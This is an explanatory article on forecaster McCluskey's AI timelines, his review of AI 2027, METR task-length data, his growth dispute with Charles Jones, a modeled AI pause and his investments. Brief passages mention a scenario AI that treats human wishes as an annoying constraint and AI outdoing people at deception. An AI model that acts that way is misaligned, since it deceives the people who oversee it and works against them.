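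In June 2024, McCluskey reviewed *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a post of the same name. Aschenbrenner predicted automated AI researchers by about 2028. McCluskey at first expected them slightly later, because AI was so weak at long-term planning. He then decided that Aschenbrenner's argument depended less on planning than he had thought, and that he wouldn't bet very much against it.

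The essay's evidence about trends, particularly in algorithms, convinced him to expect a somewhat faster intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He also raised his probability of an existential catastrophe from 12% to 15%, mainly because a close arms race seemed more likely.

In April 2025 McCluskey wrote that his timeline had been "around 2029 for a mildly superhuman coder" since mid-2024. No dated revision is known between the end of 2022 and June 2024, so any change can only be dated to that period. He is not known to have credited GPT-4 for it. The change may also be smaller than it appears, because his 2022 forecast was about human-level AI, and an AI could program better than anyone while remaining worse than most people at other work.

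### His differences with AI 2027

McCluskey's 2029 date comes from *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025), his review of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. In the scenario, an American AI company develops a superhuman coder, an AI that does the company's programming better than its best engineers. The coder speeds up research so much that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, follows about a year later. McCluskey expected the scenario to be "moderately wrong, but close enough to be scary".

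| | *AI 2027* | McCluskey |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 2027 | Around 2029, for a "mildly" superhuman one |
| Time from coder to ASI | About 1 year | About 3 years on average |
| Key decisions about AI | 2027 | 2030 more plausible |
| AI projects close enough to the lead to matter | 2 | 3 to 6, with a 20% chance of exactly 2 |
| Fire alarms fail to make people much more cautious | Yes | 50% |

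*AI 2027* gave wide ranges around its dates, and McCluskey approved of this. Its range for ASI ran from three months away to after 2100.

The number of projects matters because every other project in the scenario is at least three months behind the leading two. McCluskey didn't expect the third-place project to fall that far behind, and he wasn't sure that a three-month gap would make it irrelevant. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, which fits his range so far. But his forecast is about the time of the key decisions, which may be years away.

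He also thought that having more projects raised the chance of a fire alarm, by which he meant an event that greatly increases researchers' concern. He thought companies were behaving as if first place was worth trillions of dollars, but employees of the second- and third-place companies would still get something like a billion dollars each. In an all-out race, companies would act as if second place meant total defeat.

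He guessed that real AI would be about as loyal as a well-trained dog or horse, unlike the scenario's AI, which treats human wishes as an annoying constraint. If training did make AI disloyal, he saw a fairly good chance that developers would be warned by medium-sized problems before AI became better than people at deception. He still put the odds of a significant increase in caution at no better than even.

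### Why three years instead of one?

McCluskey referred readers to the LessWrong post *AI 2027 Is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* for some of his reasons to expect a slower intelligence explosion. Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, making only a fraction *p* of a job *s* times faster makes the whole job 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 days of programming and 40 days of waiting for experiments to run. A superhuman coder that works ten times as fast cuts the programming to 6 days and the whole project to 46, a speedup of about 2.2 times. Even instant programming would leave the 40 days of waiting, so the maximum speedup is 2.5 times.

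The main reply is that better researchers don't have to run the same experiments. Aschenbrenner had argued that automated researchers could do most projects with three to ten times less computing by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative tests. If they cut the 40 days of experiments to 10, the project would take 16 days, making it more than six times as fast. The main question is then how much of the remaining work AI can avoid or take over, and how soon.

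McCluskey accepted part of this reply. *Situational Awareness* describes a year of algorithmic progress at ten times the normal rate. He could believe that, but expected later progress to depend much more on the supply of computing. Chips and data centers take time to build, which helps explain why he allowed three years for the explosion he expected.

Adding three years to 2029 gives about 2032 for ASI, but this is only a rough guide to his view, because he called the three years a mean and didn't say whether 2029 was a mean, a median or the single most likely year. Means and medians can differ a lot. If the step to ASI had a 70% chance of taking 1.5 years, a 20% chance of taking 4 years and a 10% chance of taking 11.5 years, the mean would be 3 years but the median only 1.5.

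### METR's study of long tasks

*AI 2027* relied partly on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI testing organization METR. METR timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, then found the task length at which an AI model succeeded half the time. That length was about 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025, and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

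If a superhuman coder must handle tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours, the task length AI can handle must grow 200-fold from 50 minutes, which takes between seven and eight doublings. AI would reach that length in the second half of 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in the second half of 2027 if each takes four. The one-month threshold is arbitrary, and a 50% success rate would be poor for an engineer, but a modest change in the doubling time accounts for the whole difference between McCluskey's forecast and that of *AI 2027*.

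McCluskey wrote that the study had little effect on his timeline. He had already reached 2029 by combining many trends, which he considered more robust than relying on one. He recommended the forecaster Peter Wildeford's analysis of why this trend might mislead. He noted that some AI developers had held similar views for years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2009 that his most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025 and his expected value was 2028.

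A forecaster can reasonably leave a forecast unchanged when a new study matches it. The study might still have made McCluskey more certain of 2029, but he didn't publish a range, so readers can't tell.

### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

If METR's seven-month trend had continued from March 2025, the best models would manage tasks of about seven hours by December 2026. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which suggests progress has at least kept up with that trend. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but producing more code doesn't make it better than the best engineers.

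Task length doesn't measure code quality either. A model can finish a long task with code that the project's maintainers would reject, and a superhuman coder should rarely do that.

AI may also be worse at research than at programming, for example by settling for its first idea or missing the most important finding. Such failures of judgment would be a stronger reason to doubt a fast move from coding to ASI than to doubt that AI will become a superhuman coder.

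McCluskey's 2029 forecast is still undecided. It doesn't look too early, since AI companies have about three years left and already have stronger models that they haven't released. If it is wrong, it is more likely to be too late, because AI has repeatedly passed difficult tests sooner than forecasters expected, including most of those in the 2022 tournament. McCluskey didn't define "mildly superhuman", so a judge would have to decide what it means. An AI that beats the best engineers on well-specified problems might arrive well before one that can take over their jobs.

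## 2026: forecasts for robots, jobs and growth, and his bets on an AI pause

In 2026 McCluskey made forecasts that imply a much bigger change to the economy than his forecast of a superhuman coder around 2029. He expects robots to do general labor about as well as a typical person around 2030. He also expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with roughly 2% a year in the US over the past 150 years.

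He gave both figures in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a July 2026 blog post, after hearing the Stanford economist Charles Jones speak at Manifest, a forecasting conference. McCluskey found much of the talk sensible and thought that Jones, unlike many economists, had carefully considered the possibility that AI would become powerful soon. But in the fastest case Jones presented, growth reached only 13% by 2040.

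### How weak links slow growth

Jones's scenarios come from a model he built with his colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a fixed set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Firms automate a task when machines become the cheaper option. Total output *Y* depends on the output *Y*ᵢ of every task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

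The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit total output.

When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = Σ 1/Yᵢ. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with an output of 10, so total output is 1. If machines do five of the tasks infinitely well, total output only doubles. If they do nine infinitely well, it rises to 10 and stays there until somebody improves the tenth.

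The March 2026 version of the paper sets σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti use that value to calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, infinitely well while nothing else changed. Output would rise by less than 20%, but it would more than triple if σ were 0.75. McCluskey discussed a later version and gave σ as 0.2, which reduces the gain to about 11%.

To estimate the pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given year. They call this measurement "heroic". By their estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated nearly 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At a steady 2% a year, people would still be doing half of today's human tasks in 35 years.

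In the model, automation speeds up because it helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. But growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if the historical pattern continues. In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. The March paper put growth in that case at 9.6% in 2040, and the figure had risen to 13% by the time Jones (2026) gave the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* in May. Growth eventually becomes explosive in this case unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and McCluskey agree that AI could transform the economy, but Jones expects the change to take much longer.

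### Robots around 2030

McCluskey argued that the value of σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the bottleneck, so the main question is when that happens. He still expects limits on growth after 2030, but mostly from things like energy. He took Jones's slow case to mean that machines won't match people at general labor until the 2040s or later, and thought this difference in timing probably explained almost all of their disagreement about growth.

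He gave several reasons to expect an earlier date. He wrote that about a decade ago, AI moved from systems that learn a single task to systems whose learning carries over to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, which he considered too early to show much of its effect. He also claimed that METR's trend toward longer AI tasks extends to physical work. He thought robot software could already learn about as well as people and mainly needed more computing power and data, so the main constraint was fairly ordinary hardware engineering. He cited two papers on robot dexterity as signs that software can make up for limited hardware.

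The extension to physical work is the weakest part of this argument. A model that does well on METR's software and reasoning tasks may still be unable to control a robot reliably in an unfamiliar building. McCluskey has been too optimistic about physical automation before. In 2018 he gave 60% odds to two forecasts about self-driving vehicles, and both were wrong. Jones also uses self-driving cars as a warning, noting that more than 20 years have passed since they competed in a 2005 race run by the US defense research agency DARPA.

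Jones's best answer to McCluskey is the history of computing. Each of us has about 100 million times more transistors on our desk than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Jones's essay, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), explains that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that somebody who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become might have expected most workers to be obsolete by now, yet growth stayed at about 2%.

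If McCluskey is right about when general-purpose robots will arrive, the slow effects of earlier computers are a poor guide to what follows, because a robot that can learn any job could take over the next task that holds up production, which a fast calculator can't do. Those slow effects are still a good reason to doubt that machines will take over nearly every task within a few years.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do even 5% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks. Their examples of work that people might keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicted that by about 2030, AI would be more productive than people at any of these jobs that economic growth depends on. He allowed that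 something might prevent automation in dementia care or sports, but didn't think growth depended on them.

That qualification makes his forecast harder to test, because he could describe any job people keep as unnecessary for growth. It also doesn't fully answer Jones, since GDP includes care and teaching. As manufactured goods become cheaper, people may spend more of their income on services that still require humans. The robot industry could then expand very quickly while measured growth stayed well below 30%.

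McCluskey wrote that Jones's model should produce growth rates like McCluskey's if given his assumptions, but he didn't report testing this. A test would show how many tasks people could keep doing before growth fell below 30%. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also attributes much of the wider disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks.

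### Plan A and a labor shock in 2031

Later in July, McCluskey reviewed Plan A, a more hopeful scenario by the people who wrote *AI 2027*. His review, *Plan A, by AI-2040*, contains his latest known forecasts. In the scenario, governments agree to slow AI down. Around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at nearly all tasks, they almost completely stop further increases in its cognitive abilities. In 2040, people hand control to AIs they trust. McCluskey largely endorsed Plan A's advice and thought the plan was more realistic than most people believe.

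McCluskey's median forecast for a large labor shock, assuming no regulation, was 2031. He expected faster adoption of robots than Plan A forecasts, which he found odd because he expected other technologies to develop at the pace it forecasts or a little more slowly. Plan A limits the United States to 80 million robots in 2032, which he thought was a bit late to deal with a shock to jobs.

This forecast will be hard to score. McCluskey didn't say how many jobs a "large" shock would affect. He also expected political pressure in the US for something like a robot cap before 2031, and if the government gives in, the forecast's condition won't be met. His 2008 contracts had a similar problem, because they showed nothing about the policies of the side that lost.

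Plan A's growth figures are even higher than his:

| Forecast or scenario | Yearly growth | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| US historical average | About 2% | 35 years |
| Jones's fastest case, 2040 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| McCluskey, by 2040 | At least 30% | 2.6 years or less |
| McCluskey, with the restrictions he expects | 30–60% | 1.5–2.6 years |
| Plan A for the US, 2033–2039 | Just over 80% | 1.2 years |

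McCluskey thought Plan A's growth figure seemed high, but more plausible than most forecasts of AI's economic effects. He expected actual restrictions to be weaker than the plan's, which should raise growth, so his lower estimate reflects doubts about how fast the economy can expand.

He was about 70% confident that Plan A, if governments adopted it, would produce a multipolar world, with many roughly equal AIs pursuing different goals. He also gave about a 70% chance that reliable lie detection would arrive in time for the plan, which relies on it to check both AIs and people and so make agreements harder to break. But he worried that lie detection might not help with an AI that wrongly believes its goals match people's.

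Plan A lets computing power keep growing during the slowdown. Tom Davidson, who writes about intelligence explosions, had objected that if the agreement collapsed, the extra computing power would make a race to superintelligence faster and more dangerous. McCluskey wasn't sure it would, because researchers would also have learned more about aligning AI by then. He thought what they knew at the start of an explosion might matter more than how fast it went.

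In 2025 he had given even odds that fire alarms would fail to make people much more cautious. He now thought the world was "approximately on track" for alarms strong enough to scare governments into something like Plan A, though he had little confidence in this prediction.

### What a pause would do to share prices

McCluskey had already modeled a related scenario in *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?*, posted on 31 May 2026. He wanted to know how a pause would affect his investments and how much political opposition its costs would create. In his median case, the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls 27.8% immediately and is still down 17.6% a year later.

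In the scenario, job losses and alarming accidents lead governments to decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts the most powerful data centers for two years. Spending on AI training initially falls by 90%, and AI's abilities improve at a fifth of the speed they would without regulation. After the pause, progress speeds up to half the unregulated rate. McCluskey has robotics continue almost as before, because he was moderately confident that AI already had nearly enough general intelligence for robots to transform the economy.

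He modeled this pause because it would matter a lot if governments chose it, but he did not forecast that they would. He said he couldn't predict what regulation would come out of the political debate he expected in 2027. In July he wrote that he would predict the broad outlines of this scenario from "fairly competent governments", which leaves open how competent he expects governments to be.

The model also assumes that, without a pause, economic growth would gradually rise to 30% by 2040. McCluskey described this mainly as what markets would predict in 2028, and thought growth could be higher. In his reply to Jones, however, he gave "at least 30%" as his own forecast.

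AI labs lose 68.9% of their value, semiconductor companies 56.2%, and the largest cloud and data center companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, 34.1%. Companies outside AI fall 12% but recover almost completely within a year. Lower interest rates tend to support share prices, and McCluskey expected rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause, compared with 11% without any AI regulation. His S&P 500 total includes $3 trillion for the AI labs. If the labs aren't in the index by 2028, the index would fall 26% on the same figures.

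He tested how much the result depended on each assumption:

| Assumption | Range | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5–31.8% |
| How much of AI's near-term value depends on new training runs | Low to high | 22.2–31.2% |
| Yearly growth in available computing | 40% to 80% | 24.1–30.8% |
| AI progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5–30.3% |
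| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5–29.6% |
| How much easy progress remains | Little to plenty | 27.1–28.4% |

The estimate depends most on how important AI is to growth and how much it depends on new training. Changing both assumptions together gives a range of 18.9% to 35.9%. The length of the pause matters surprisingly little. Most of the revenue is lost after the pause, because the AI industry restarts at about half the size it would have reached and then grows more slowly. Before discounting, the two years of the pause account for less than $2 trillion of the roughly $540 trillion in revenue lost by 2040.

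These sums are a reason to treat the 27.8% figure as a rough estimate. The model implies that the AI sector would lose about $840 trillion in value, although McCluskey assumed that the whole index was worth only $72 trillion before the pause. The predicted fall must therefore depend heavily on how the model converts long-run losses into share prices, which the post leaves to the accompanying code. McCluskey himself warned that the numbers rested on "some fairly arbitrary assumptions".

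AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but this doesn't test the model, because there was no pause.

### His bets on Manifold

McCluskey wrote that he considered a pause more likely than most people did, and that he had been "modestly bidding up" four markets on Manifold. They asked:

- whether a global AI pause will have been enacted, on the condition that humanity survives to 2035
- whether a global pause on the largest training runs will happen at any point before AGI
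- whether AI development will pause for at least six months
- whether an international pause on large training runs will be in effect on 1 January 2028

He had listed the first three in *Progress Toward an AI Stock Bubble* on 13 May, where he said he was buying "cautiously". He added the January 2028 market by the end of the month. That market's deadline is very close to the start of his scenario, so he would lose the bet if the pause he modeled began even a few days late.

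His buying shows only that he thought the price was too low. Around early 2025, the January 2028 market was at 5%, according to the page for a different market, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. At that price, a share that pays 100 if the pause happens costs 5. A trader who believes the chance is 60% would buy, but so would one who believes it is 10%, because they expect to double their money on average even though they think the pause probably won't happen.

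McCluskey gave no probability of his own for an AI pause, and he didn't publish the sizes, prices or profits of his bets on one. The sizes might reveal more about how likely he thought a pause was, but they wouldn't directly give a probability, because traders also limit their bets to avoid large losses or to save money for other markets.

In his dispute with Jones, he cited four Manifold markets about robots as "somewhat closer" to his model than to Jones and Tonetti's, without saying that he had traded them. They covered making coffee (the Coffee Test), loading a dishwasher within five years, a reliable general household robot before 2030, and the manufacture of two million humanoid robots before 2031. He didn't quote their prices, so the post doesn't show how closely traders agreed with him.

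These markets also set a lower standard than his forecast does. A robot could load dishwashers reliably and still be unable to do most jobs. Two million humanoid robots would be only a fortieth of the number Plan A allows in the United States in 2032, and McCluskey expected that limit to slow growth significantly. None of his four posts discussed here cites a Metaculus forecast.

### Selling AI shares

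McCluskey became a net seller of AI shares in April 2026, after buyers grew less patient and prices rose quickly. By mid-May he had reduced his net investment in shares from a more usual 130% of his portfolio's value, which requires borrowing, to slightly below 100%. He still thought his portfolio might move about five times as much as the overall market.

He compared the market to the dot-com boom at some point between late 1998 and autumn 1999. He suspected that a major top was at least two months away, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the bubble grew for another two years. He also thought one to three more large corrections were likely before the top. The market's drop in the autumn came more than two months after his forecast, but it could be either a correction or the start of a longer decline.

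By the end of May, he had another reason to sell, the possibility of a pause. He saw "a very real chance" that debate over one would affect AI shares within a year, and was taking profits at a rate of 1% to 2% a week. In the comments on his pause post, he wrote that the memory chip company Micron made up around a third of his net worth, although he hadn't meant it to exceed 25%. If Micron fell as much as semiconductor companies do in his model, he would lose nearly a fifth of his wealth on that holding alone.

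He sold because his positions had grown too large and because he worried about how governments would react to AI becoming more powerful, so the sales are not evidence that he had become pessimistic about AI's abilities. He wrote that he would probably support a pause by the time one was politically feasible, but that the time was "not yet quite right". He had donated to one group that helps legislators get competent advice on AI rules and another that researches ways to verify compliance.
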